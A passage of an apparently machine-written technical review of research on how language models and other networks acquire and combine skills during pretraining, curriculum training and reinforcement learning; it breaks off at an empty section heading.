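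Research on factual knowledge comes closer to identifying a skill that helps models learn another. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models had to learn the attributes of many individuals. They first learned how common each attribute was overall, then their performance plateaued before they began to connect attributes to particular people. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. During it, the models developed attention circuits for recalling facts. When the researchers gave another model the attention patterns of a partly trained one, patterns from later in training worked better, and most of the improvement came from changes during the plateau. Learning how to retrieve facts therefore seems to make them easier to learn.

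A sudden rise in correct answers can also follow a longer build-up. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) tested 40 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on facts. When the answer was a person's name, the right name was among the model's candidates fairly early in training, but the model learned to rank it first only later. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could recover correct answers on eight tasks before the models could produce them, though the usual doubts about probes apply.

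Models can also lose a skill after acquiring it. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models learn and forget facts throughout pretraining, and that they forget some facts even while training on text that mentions them more than a thousand times. Howe found that the 70-million-parameter Pythia lost much of its induction ability late in training. The first checkpoint above a threshold therefore doesn't necessarily mark a lasting change.

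### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth loss curve

All these studies begin with a list of skills to test, so they can't find skills that nobody thought of. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduced POLCA, a method that starts from the loss instead. It divides the change in loss both by example and by direction of movement in parameter space.

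The researchers first choose the directions. At regular checkpoints, they find the direction in which the slope of the loss changes fastest, leaving out any overlap with directions they already have. They later drop directions along which the average loss didn't fall.

They then calculate how much the movement along each direction changed the loss on each example. For an example x and a direction b, the change between two checkpoints is approximately

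(b · ∇L(x, θₜ)) × (b · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)),

plus a small correction for curvature. The first factor is the slope of the loss on that example along b, and the second is how far the parameters moved along b. If the slope is −2 and the parameters moved by 0.1, the loss on this example fell by about 0.2. The same movement may have raised the loss on another example.

Adding up these changes over training gives one curve for each pair of example and direction. A clustering program then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes. Examples in the same group may rely on the same skill, and one example can belong to different groups for different directions.

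Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter transformer that was learning to add three-digit numbers. When they clustered the ordinary loss curves, they found groups for the different digit positions but none for carrying. At most 51% of the digits in any group received a carry, about the same as in a random selection of tens and hundreds digits. With POLCA, they found a group in which 97% of the digits received a carry, even though the method was given no information about carries.

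They also looked for breakthroughs after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off, and found them in 35.5% of the POLCA groups and none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But their formula picks out the point of greatest acceleration in a curve, and even a gentle curve has one. The 35.5% is therefore the share of groups whose sharpest turn came after step 1,000, however slight that turn was. The result also depends on the choice of directions. With random directions, carries still made up 90% of the best group, but only 3% of groups had a late breakthrough.

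A jump along one direction also might not change what the model can do, because movement along other directions may offset it. To connect the hidden breakthroughs to skills, researchers would have to check whether the model's answers to problems that require carrying improved at the same time, or undo the movement along that direction and see which answers got worse.

In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups based on grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Applying it to large models would be difficult because the calculation takes a lot of computation, and the addition experiment measured the loss every 20 steps, far more often than most public checkpoints allow.

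### Forecasting a training run

If models acquire skills in a predictable order, developers might use early skills to forecast later ones. Liu and colleagues suggest using their tasks to check whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule. A useful forecast would also have to include when a skill will appear and avoid predicting skills that never appear.

Howe tested such forecasts on induction. Earlier experiments had shown that one part of the induction circuit, the previous-token head, speeds up the formation of the rest. He trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The models learned induction in almost exactly the same order as they developed previous-token heads, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The head appeared a median of 975 steps before induction, about 15% of the time that induction took to appear. A rule based on the loss ranked the models equally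 well but only 50 steps ahead, so it mostly detected induction as it appeared.

Howe then created an artificial language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself, and removed the repetition that a model needs to learn induction. Previous-token heads still formed, so the forecast of induction was wrong in all ten runs. Even a real prerequisite for a skill can form for another reason, without the skill following. When he also required early signs of copying in the model's predictions, the false alarms disappeared.

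Forecasts for larger models usually rely on statistics instead of a known circuit. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each token of an expert's written solution. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognise the next step from the preceding ones, so this measure can improve while the test score is stuck at chance. The paper uses early checkpoints to forecast accuracy at up to 18 times as much computation, with about half the error of existing methods. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a separate network to predict later scores from a run's earlier scores and its token-by-token predictions. Neither method uses information about which skills depend on which, so their success is not evidence that models build some skills from others.

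Researchers outside the leading companies can test these ideas only on models with public checkpoints, and the largest in these studies has 32 billion parameters. Often only one run of each large model is public, so researchers can't test whether an early skill predicts differences between runs. The developers of the strongest models don't generally publish their checkpoints, so outsiders can't check whether harder abilities, such as writing a long program or proving a theorem, emerge in as regular an order as simple ones like forming plurals and capitalizing words.

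## Experiments that teach the component skills first

To test whether a model needed its earlier skills to learn later ones, researchers have to train networks again, changing either the data or its order. Some experiments add training on a simpler skill, before the main training or alongside it. Others keep the same data but present the easy examples first. So far, the evidence that extra training helps is clearer than the evidence that reordering does.

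### Mapping which skills help which

In *Skill-it!*, Chen and colleagues drew maps of skills in which an arrow, or edge, from skill A to skill B means that training on A reduces the data needed to learn B. To find the edges, they trained a model on each skill alone and on each pair of skills, for the same number of steps. They drew an edge from A to B if the loss on B was lower after training on both than after training on B alone. This takes 210 training runs for 20 skills, so they also used a faster test with one short run per skill. In that test, they drew an edge whenever training on A alone lowered the loss on B. This is a much looser test, because a shared vocabulary or layout would also lower the loss.

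One task was a logic puzzle with statements such as "a = 1, b = not a, c = b", in scrambled order. Finding the third variable requires finding the first two. A model that practised all three equally reached the target loss on the third in 35.9% fewer steps than one that practised only the third. Because only a third of its examples were about the third variable, it needed about a fifth as many of those examples as the other model. The effect on real text was smaller. A model that practised writing questions in English and Spanish and answering questions in both languages had a 4.1% lower loss on writing Spanish questions than one that practised only that task, with a quarter as many examples of it.

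The maps depended heavily on how the researchers divided the data. When they treated types of instruction as skills, 97.4% of the possible edges were present, meaning that nearly every skill helped with every other. When they treated sources of legal text as skills, only 3.9% were present, so almost no skill helped with another. Neither map is therefore much use for choosing what to teach first.

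To use a map, their method adjusts the training mixture in rounds. The share of skill i is proportional to

exp(η Σⱼ AᵢⱼLⱼ),

where Aᵢⱼ is how much skill i helps skill j, Lⱼ is the current loss on skill j (summed over recent rounds in practice), and η controls how strongly the mixture responds. The model therefore practises a skill for as long as the skills that it helps are still poor. On puzzles with five variables, this gave 99.4% accuracy, while random sampling and sorting by difficulty both left the loss stuck on four of the five skills. But the researchers had made some skills rarer than others in the data. Simply practising all five equally also lowered the loss on every skill, though more slowly, so part of the gain came from giving the rare skills enough practice.

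Skill-it did less well in a later comparison by some of the same researchers. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of text sources, such as books, scientific papers and computer code. Neither Skill-it nor three other methods consistently beat an equal mixture of the sources. The researchers traced the problem to inaccurate estimates of how much each source helps the others, which Skill-it measures only once, before the main training. A new method that kept updating these estimates beat the equal mixture on all six combinations, but only by 0.27 points of perplexity on average. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a perplexity of 11 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. Because each source contains many skills, this result is only limited evidence about whether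 one skill helps another, but it does show how hard it is to use such estimates to train better language models.

### Symbols before text

In another group of experiments, a model trains briefly on meaningless symbols, a stage called pre-pretraining, before it trains on ordinary text. Because the symbols contain no facts or words, any benefit must come from something more abstract.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained language models on strings of brackets before training them on text. Every opening bracket has a matching closing one. In one version the pairs are nested, as in ([{}]), and in another they can cross, as in ([{])}. To predict the next symbol, a model has to keep track of which brackets are still open, much as a reader of a long sentence has to remember the subject until reaching its verb. A model with a billion parameters that began with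 about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same loss on text as a model trained only on text.

Comparisons with other training data rule out several simpler explanations for the benefit of brackets. In a model with 160 million parameters, starting with random strings or strings that repeat themselves raised the later loss on text. Brackets also worked better than the same amount of extra text. Strings with the same statistics for single symbols, pairs and triples as the brackets, but without the rule that brackets must match, were less useful than real brackets. Beyond a certain point, more bracket training made the model worse at text.

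The same study tested whether the model reused its bracket-trained attention heads for text. After the bracket training, the researchers identified the half of the heads that mattered most for brackets. They then trained the model on text and removed the other half. The model predicted text better with the bracket heads than with a random half, so these heads were still important. But they may be heads that any task would need.

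In small networks, the benefit depends closely on the first task. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, first trained two-layer transformers on simple procedures, such as removing duplicates from a list or updating a row of cells by a fixed rule (a cellular automaton). They then trained them on four other tasks. The table gives the final accuracy in percent. "Recall" means finding one item among 30 pairs, and "reversed addition" means addition written with the ones digit first, so that carries run in the direction of writing.

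| Trained first on | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 59 | 76 | 83 |
| Removing duplicates | 19 | 53 | 45 | 94 |
| Removing duplicates, keeping only the attention layers | 89 | 81 | 54 | 98 |
| Cellular automaton | 11 | 70 | 91 | 77 |

Training first on removing duplicates helped with sorting but badly hurt reversed addition. It hardly helped recall until the researchers kept the trained attention layers and reset the MLPs to random values. The attention layers had evidently learned something useful for recall, while the MLPs had learned something that interfered with it. Testing for prerequisite skills by transferring whole networks would have missed most of this benefit. The researchers also shuffled the symbols within the sequences of each task's most helpful procedure. The benefit disappeared, so it didn't come from extra training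 alone.

Larger models also benefited. After training on about two million tokens of such procedures, a model needed 55% of the usual amount of web text to reach the same loss. The figures were 67% for computer code and 86% for mathematics.

The longest of these experiments tested individual skills as well as loss. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino first trained a 254-million-parameter model on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal derivations. The model was given premises, such as "P implies Q" and "P", and a conclusion to reach, and had to write the next step, in this case "Q". They then replaced the parts of the model that represent individual symbols and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of text. They compared it with a model trained only on text and with two that were trained on brackets or simple algorithms (sorting, removing duplicates and merging lists) before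 text.

| Trained first on | Final accuracy on 17 tasks | Final perplexity on text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.3% | 11.18 |
| Algorithms | 76.8% | 11.09 |
| Brackets | 80.3% | 11.07 |
| Formal derivations | 87.4% | 11.07 |

The model that started with derivations reached 80% average accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model trained only on text. The text-only model finished at 77.3%, so it must have passed 80% earlier and then declined, unless the 36 billion tokens are counted to the end of its run. Perplexity improved by only about 1%, a difference of 0.01 in the loss. By the Chinchilla formula, about 11 billion extra tokens of text would have the same effect. Derivations and brackets gave the same perplexity but differed by 7 points on the tasks, so overall loss is a poor guide to which skills a model has.

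The 10-point gain on the tasks is less certain than it looks. The researchers kept only the tasks from Liu and colleagues' set on which at least one model had reached 80%. This leaves out tasks that no model learned, where the difference may have been small. If the models had scored equally on the rest of the 53 simple tasks, the gap over the whole set would be about 3 points. The researchers also did only one full run of each kind, and otherwise identical models trained with different random seeds can learn a skill at quite different times.

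The poor result for algorithms fits the finding that the choice of first task matters, but the amount of training on that task may matter too. Jiang and colleagues found that the same three algorithms helped when they used roughly a thousandth as many tokens. The bracket model was also trained on brackets for about 80 times as long as Hu and colleagues had found best for crossing brackets. With less of this initial training, algorithms and brackets might both have compared better with derivations.

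None of these experiments identifies a component skill in the strict sense. Forming a plural doesn't involve formal logic, yet the model trained on derivations first was better at word forms. Practice with derivations may teach a general operation, such as finding a matching symbol earlier in the text and copying what goes with it. The experiments didn't test this explanation.

### Kindergarten for recurrent networks

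Neuroscientists have run experiments in which the first tasks are parts of the final one. They often model animal behaviour with recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and carry an internal state forward. These networks usually start from random parameters, whereas a laboratory rat starts an experiment with a lifetime of experience.

*Composition of simple computational tasks captures the inductive biases of animals* (Hocker, Constantinople and Savin, 2024) gave networks a wagering task designed for rats. In each trial, the network is told the size of a reward and must decide how long to wait for it before giving up and starting a new trial. The delay is random, and in 20% of trials the reward never comes. The task also switches without warning between periods of mostly low, mostly high and mixed rewards. In a low period, a medium reward is worth a longer wait, because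 the next trial would probably offer a smaller one. To do well, the network has to infer the current period from recent offers.

The researchers divided this task into four simpler ones: remembering a value, counting time, adding up a signal and inferring the hidden period. Networks that learned these "kindergarten" tasks before going through the stages used to train the rats earned more than networks that went through only those stages. They also waited longer for the same medium reward in low periods than in high ones, as rats do. Networks trained with the other schemes either ignored the period or reacted to it in the wrong direction. Kindergarten tasks unrelated to the wager did not produce the rats' behaviour, which suggests that the content of the early training mattered, not just the amount.

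The benefit is harder to attribute to the order of training, because the networks kept training on the kindergarten tasks during the final stage. The inference task also gave them direct labels for the current period, which they would otherwise have had to infer from rewards. The benefit may therefore have come from labelling an intermediate step, which in theory can also make hard functions learnable.

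In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, networks learned each of three complex choice tasks in fewer trials if they had first learned a simple choice task, and in fewer still if they had also learned one with risky rewards. These counts include only trials on the final task. The pretrained networks had more training in total, which the researchers treated as part of what they were testing. The comparison therefore shows that earlier learning carried over, but not that it reduced the total amount of training.

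Practising part of a task can also be useless or even harmful, because a simpler version of the task can teach a shortcut instead of a component skill. *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* describes networks that were first trained on a single type of trial from a task involving short and long cues. The networks learned to respond after any long cue, which was enough for that type of trial. On the full task, they did no better than networks without the early training, and further training did little to correct the habit.

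### Sorting examples from easy to hard

Most research on curricula orders examples by difficulty without considering which skills they require. The largest such experiment, *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020), trained more than 25,000 networks to classify images. Training started with part of the data and gradually added the rest on one of 180 schedules, from easy to hard, from hard to easy or in random order. With the usual amount of training, none of the three orders significantly improved on ordinary training with shuffled data.

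Wu and colleagues compared the best of 180 schedules with the best of 180 groups of ordinary runs, because even if the schedules had no effect, the best of them would typically beat the average by about 2.7 standard deviations through luck. Starting with easy images did help when they cut training from 35,200 steps to 1,760 or fewer, or when many of the labels were wrong. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) similarly reports that, in simplified networks, a curriculum made learning faster in every setting tested but didn't necessarily improve the final result much.

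Language models show much the same pattern. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) sorted 10 billion tokens of web text by each of six measures of difficulty, such as the length of each text and the variety of its vocabulary. Five of the six orders beat random order for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, after which most of the advantage faded. They report that curricula needed 18–45% fewer steps to match random order, across several kinds of schedule. The 45% figure is for reaching 99.5% of the random-order model's best score. Scores rise slowly late in training, so a tiny difference in accuracy can look like a large saving in steps. They also ran each combination of measure and schedule only once, so some of the best results may be luck.

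Elgaar and Amiri (2026) found a different benefit in longer training runs. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, they trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens, sorting the same text by word frequency, by the age at which people learn the words, or by variety of verbs. In models with up to 160 million parameters, sorting prevented a deterioration late in training that occurred with random order. The difference was small at 410 million parameters and above. Reversing the verb-variety order removed most of its accuracy advantage, so the direction of the sorting mattered.

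Sorting the training text doesn't seem to have made one skill learnable by teaching another first. Elgaar and Amiri used measurements of the smallest model's parameters to divide its training into phases, and found the same sequence of phases under every order. Only the time spent in each phase changed. The effects on grammar were mixed. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average, while sorting by word frequency cut accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14. Sorting also changed when the model saw different subject matter. The order by word frequency put a lot of computer code first, which most people wouldn't consider an easy introduction to English.

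In the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters, 13 teams tried a curriculum. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that most of them got no consistent improvement. The order may have to suit the model rather than a human idea of difficulty. In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025), ordering examples by their measured influence on a model's training beat random order by up to 12 percentage points with one type of model and up to 5 with another.

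Ordering examples from easy to hard can fail to help even when they have a clear logical structure. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) reports that this ordering had no consistent advantage over random order when pretrained language models were trained further on artificial deduction problems with a fixed budget.

### The curriculum already present in shuffled data

These results are compatible if ordinary data already contain the simpler examples that a network needs. A large collection of text includes short sums as well as long ones, and simple sentences as well as complicated ones. Even when these are shuffled together, the network learns the easy ones first because they lower the loss soonest, so sorting them by difficulty mostly imposes an order that training would have followed anyway. Wu and colleagues found that their networks learned images in nearly the same order whether the easy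 images came first or the order was random.

The benefit of teaching a component skill first would be larger in short runs. Suppose the skill takes a million examples to learn and appears in a tenth of the data. The network would need 10 million examples to learn it from shuffled data but only one million if the relevant examples came first, a head start of 9 million. That is 45% of a run of 20 million examples, but less than 1% of a run of a billion. Even these percentages overstate the benefit, because the network trained on shuffled data learns other things from the other 9 million examples.

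If the component appears only once in 100,000 examples, the network would need 100 billion shuffled examples to learn it. Extra practice could then determine whether the network ever learns the later skill. This would explain the strongest results in favour of teaching components. For example, Michaud and colleagues' networks learned 16-bit parity only if they also practised simpler parities. Training on brackets and derivations may work for the same reason, since it gives concentrated practice at something that text requires only occasionally.

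On this account, including simpler material matters more than when it appears. Michaud and colleagues mixed their simple tasks with the hard one throughout training, and a random mixture of all the stages also worked in the parity experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues. The main experiments with symbols compare models trained with and without the extra material, so they can't show that it has to come first. Hu and colleagues point out that mixing brackets into the text might work even better. Training three models on the same brackets and text, with the brackets first, last or spread throughout, would separate the benefit of the material from the benefit of the order.

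## Reinforcement learning and the combining of skills

Language models learn most of their skills by imitating text, but developers often train them further on problems whose answers a program can check. In this form of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Nobody shows the model how to combine the skills it already has. Whether it learns to combine them depends partly on how often it succeeds at the start and on which problems it practises.

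### Learning from final answers

The studies below mostly use a method called GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, often eight. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r),

where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training raises the probability of solutions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

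If all eight solutions are wrong, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a solution that fails at the last step gets the same reward as nonsense. This resembles the difficulty with parity, where a partial solution doesn't lower the loss.

Component skills can get the model past this obstacle by making the first successes common enough to reinforce. Suppose a problem takes three steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, independently. It solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, so fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If separate practice raises each step to 50%, the model solves the problem 12.5% of the time, and 66% of groups contain both right and wrong solutions. At 90% per step, 92% of groups do.

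The calculation assumes that the model attempts to chain the steps. A model that never passes the result of one step to the next will keep failing, however good it gets at the individual steps. Developers can also start with easier problems or reveal part of the solution, as Amani and colleagues did with linked parities.

### New skills or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new skills or makes existing ones more reliable. Much of the argument concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

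pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose training raises p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from 2% to 60%. The trained model is far ahead with one attempt, but the difference almost vanishes with 256, because the original model then succeeds 99.4% of the time. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025 when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning. Other researchers found that the "aha moments" credited to such training, in which a model seems to notice its own mistake, already occurred before reinforcement learning.

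In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) make a stronger case for this view with a controlled experiment, because they chose which methods the model knew. Their problems use arithmetic with remainders after division by 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. A forward solution applies the operations in order, using x for the starting number if it is unknown. A backward solution starts from the end and undoes the operations.

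The researchers first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture of both on problems with two to five operations. They then trained it with reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in percent on problems with six to nine operations.

| Solutions imitated | Before reinforcement learning | After practice on 2–5 operations | After practice on 6–9 operations |
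|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

The model that had both methods had been choosing between them at random, but within about 40 training steps it learned to match the method to the problem. The forward-only model never learned the backward method, although it had much to gain from it. It solved only 11% of the problems that asked for the starting number, barely more than the 9% expected from guessing, and its accuracy on them did not improve. Reinforcement learning also produced what Krishnamurthy and colleagues call the improvement of an existing strategy. The backward-only model's accuracy on problems that asked for the starting number rose from 39% to 96% with practice on the longer ones.

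Pass@k can make a model look more capable than it is. With only 11 possible answers, a model that guesses at random has a 95% chance of being right at least once in 32 attempts. Yuan and colleagues also object that if the original model can already solve most of the test problems given enough attempts, the test leaves little room to detect a new skill. A gap that persists at large k is also inconclusive, because a model that finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts has only a 5% chance of finding it in 512.

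Part of the dispute is over what counts as new. Training can reinforce a correct solution only after it appears in some attempt, so in that sense reinforcement learning always amplifies something. But training proceeds in rounds. Once a model links two steps reliably, it will sometimes link three, and training can then reinforce that. Eventually the model may regularly write solutions that the original would have produced once in a billion attempts, so the term "amplification" is accurate but doesn't convey much about what the model can now do.

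### Composing functions the model already knows

To see what reinforcement learning adds, researchers need to control which skills a model has beforehand. Yuan and colleagues invented 25 functions that change a string of characters, for example by reordering or filtering it, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solve problems with the definitions in view, then trained it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each function did. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems that used some of the functions and tested it on problems that used the others.

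When the researchers rewarded only problems with a single function, the model reached about 90% on those but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. When they rewarded pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)), it reached 64% on pairs of the other functions. Its accuracy also rose from about 5% to 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. It had never practised chains that long, so it had evidently learned something about chaining in general.

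The procedure it learned wasn't fully reliable. If every function in a chain had the same chance of success, 64% accuracy on pairs would imply 80% per function and 51% on chains of three, well above the actual result. After training, 55% of errors were mistakes about single functions, while errors from ignoring or misreading the nesting had dropped substantially.

For comparison, the researchers repeatedly trained a copy of the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs. This copy reached only 15% on pairs of new functions and never more than 2.6% on chains of three. The result is good evidence that the training method matters, but it doesn't show which feature of the method is responsible. One difference is that reinforcement learning also makes wrong solutions less likely, while imitation uses only the correct ones.

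Some of what the model learned carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target number. After practice on string functions alone, a model that already had the basic Countdown skills solved 35% of puzzles at the third level of difficulty.

### Combining memory with a passage of text

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested two skills that differ more from each other. They wrote biographies of invented people, linked by 39 relations such as "spouse" and "business partner". Some questions required the model to recall facts from its training, others to find facts in an accompanying passage. Composite questions required both. For example, the passage might name a magazine's new chief editor, and the model would have to recall the occupation of the editor's business partner.

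The table gives a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy, in percent, on composite questions. "Familiar patterns" are sequences of relations that also occur in the composite training questions, but about different people. "New sequences" put familiar relations in a new order, and sequences with "unseen relations" include at least one relation that appears in no training question.

| Training | Familiar patterns | New sequences | Unseen relations |
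|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, composite questions only | 90 | 76 | 18 |
| Supervised, both components | 35 | 28 | 24 |
| Both components, then reinforcement learning on the components | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Both components, then reinforcement learning on composite questions | 73 | 61 | 51 |
| Supervised, components and composite questions mixed | 80 | 63 | 43 |

Supervised training on about 181,000 composite questions did very well on familiar patterns but poorly on unseen relations, with 18% accuracy (an appendix table gives 8% for what appears to be the same test). Teaching both components first and then applying reinforcement learning to only 12,800 composite questions raised accuracy on unseen relations to 51%. Reinforcement learning on the components alone added little, much as in the experiment with string functions.

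Reinforcement learning was less effective after supervised training on composite questions than after training on the components. In a direct comparison, models trained on composite questions first reached 33% on unseen relations, while models that learned the components first reached 51%. Over three runs, the averages were 32% and 49%. The components-first models kept their advantage when the researchers matched the number of supervised examples and the number of steps in each.

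But both approaches scored about 67% on new sequences of familiar relations. With a small Llama model, training on composite questions first gave better results on new sequences (72% against 59%) but worse results on unseen relations (17% against 37%). Learning the components first therefore helped the models most with unseen relations, and didn't generally help them combine familiar relations in new sequences.

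In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, teaching both components clearly helped reinforcement learning create a new composite skill, but their conclusion that both are a strict prerequisite is too strong. Models taught only one component generalized much less well after the same reinforcement learning, but they still gained more from it than models that had started with a small set of composite questions. Supervised training on a mixture of components and composites also reached 43% on unseen relations, so most of the improvement over composite questions alone didn't require reinforcement learning.

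Their pass@k results fit both sides of the wider dispute. Reinforcement learning still gave a clear advantage at 512 attempts for models that had learned the components first, but the advantage had disappeared by 32 attempts for models that started with composite questions.

### Why separately trained skills often fail to combine

Other experiments had much less success. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of mathematical skills separately, then tested it on problems that required both. Its accuracy on the separate skills often exceeded 69%. Its accuracy at counting shapes in rotated polygons, for example, started at 13% and rose by nearly 70 percentage points. Accuracy on the combined problems mostly improved by 6 points or less.

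Some of these combinations demand more than chaining. In one, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and the real roots of a polynomial. It then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4.

The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model that lists the real roots of both polynomials and compares them will miss it. To find it, the model has to factor the polynomials or adapt the method for integers to them. Sun and colleagues chose problems that can't be solved by applying one skill after the other, so a failure on them doesn't show that the model would fail to chain the same skills.

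Chaining can also fail. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained some models on single data-structure operations, such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one, and others on sequences of five to ten operations. Training on single operations often improved performance on those operations, but helped little or not at all on sequences that mixed insertion and deletion. Training on sequences improved both. The same pattern appeared in three model families and in a small test in which models had to call software functions.

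They first explain how errors accumulate. Even if isolated practice covers every situation in the right proportions, a task with T steps can fail up to T times as often as a single step. A 2% error rate per step could become a 40% failure rate over 20 steps. Sequences also produce situations that are rare in isolated practice, and the model may make more mistakes in them. Success on sequences, however, requires success on single steps, because a wrong first step usually ruins the final answer. A model that solves 95% of sequences must therefore get at least about 95% of their first steps right.

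The amount of practice may also contribute. He and colleagues gave both groups of models the same number of training steps, but a sequence contains five to ten operations and an isolated problem contains only one. The models that practised sequences therefore performed many more operations. A comparison with equal numbers of operations would show how much of the benefit comes from practice at combining them.

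Comparing the study designs side by side makes these results look less contradictory. The third column shows whether the researchers rewarded the model for solving composed problems.

| Study | Composed examples in the researchers' earlier training | Composed problems rewarded | Gain on composed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | No | No | Little |
| Yuan and colleagues | No | Yes, pairs | Large |
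| Cheng and colleagues | No | No | Little |
| Cheng and colleagues | No | Yes | Large |
| Sun and colleagues | No | No | Mostly little |
| He and colleagues | No | No | Mostly little |
| He and colleagues | No | Yes | Large |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Yes, two parts | Yes, three to five parts | Large |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | No | Yes, three to five parts | None |

Models gained little without rewards for composed problems, even when they became very good at the parts. With such rewards, they improved a great deal in every case but one. The exception was in a second experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who chained several of their arithmetic problems so that each answer fed into the next. Models that had imitated two-part examples learned to solve chains of three to five parts, but models that had imitated only single problems didn't improve at all. The researchers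 note that this is in tension with the results on string functions.

The starting point may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues began with two-part problems, and their model must have solved some of these at first, or it would have had no successes to learn from. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight to problems with three or more parts. A guess in their task is right one time in 11, so some bad solutions would also have earned rewards. Their model was smaller, and it had trained on about 2,000 worked examples up to 20 times, which may have made it less likely to depart from their format. The Llama model had also probably seen many composed examples during pretraining, in the form of nested function calls in computer code. One test of this explanation would be to take a model that had imitated only single-part solutions and reward it on two-part problems first.

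Similarity between the skills also seems to matter. Each string function takes a string and returns a string, so any function's output can serve as another's input. In *OMEGA*, the two best-matched pairs of skills produced gains of 7.5 and 15 points on combined problems, even though training didn't reward combining them. Replacing one skill in a pair with a related one shrank the gain substantially, and replacing both often removed or reversed it.

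### Chaining ordinary mathematics problems

If models lack rewards for composed problems, developers can make such problems from existing ones. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did this mainly because many existing problems had become too easy, the opposite of the near-zero problem. A model also learns nothing from a problem when it gets all eight attempts right. As the 4-billion-parameter model practised 12,000 mathematics problems, the share it always solved rose to about 75%, leaving about 3,000 that were still useful.

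Their method replaces a number in one problem with a quantity that depends on the answer to another. Suppose the answer to the first problem is 7 and the second contains the number 1. In the combined problem, X is the first answer, Y replaces the 1, and Y is 6 less than X. The answer is the same as the second problem's, but the model normally has to solve the first to reach it. If a model solves each problem 95% of the time, it gets all eight attempts right on 66% of single problems but only 44% of pairs.

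On four sets of competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 16.6% accuracy after ordinary reinforcement learning and 20.2% after training on pairs. It reached 23.5% when training started with single problems and moved on to pairs, and 26.3% when training then continued to chains of three. Training on only 12,000 pairs, the same as the number of original problems, still gave 18.8%, so the larger supply of problems explains only part of the gain.

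Models with 8 and 14 billion parameters gained 5 to 6 points from training on pairs. A 30-billion-parameter model gained 14, but ordinary training had left it slightly below the 4-billion-parameter one, so a poor baseline run may have inflated the difference. The competition problems aren't chains, so the improvement is useful in practice but harder to interpret. The models may have learned to combine skills better, or they may only have benefited from harder practice material.

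A program can also do some of the combining. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) let a model write code that splits a long task into short pieces and sends each to a separate copy of a model. After reinforcement learning on short tasks, this system did well on tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the model alone improved less. The code held the intermediate results, so the network could keep using its skills on inputs of a familiar size.

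### Which solution shapes come first

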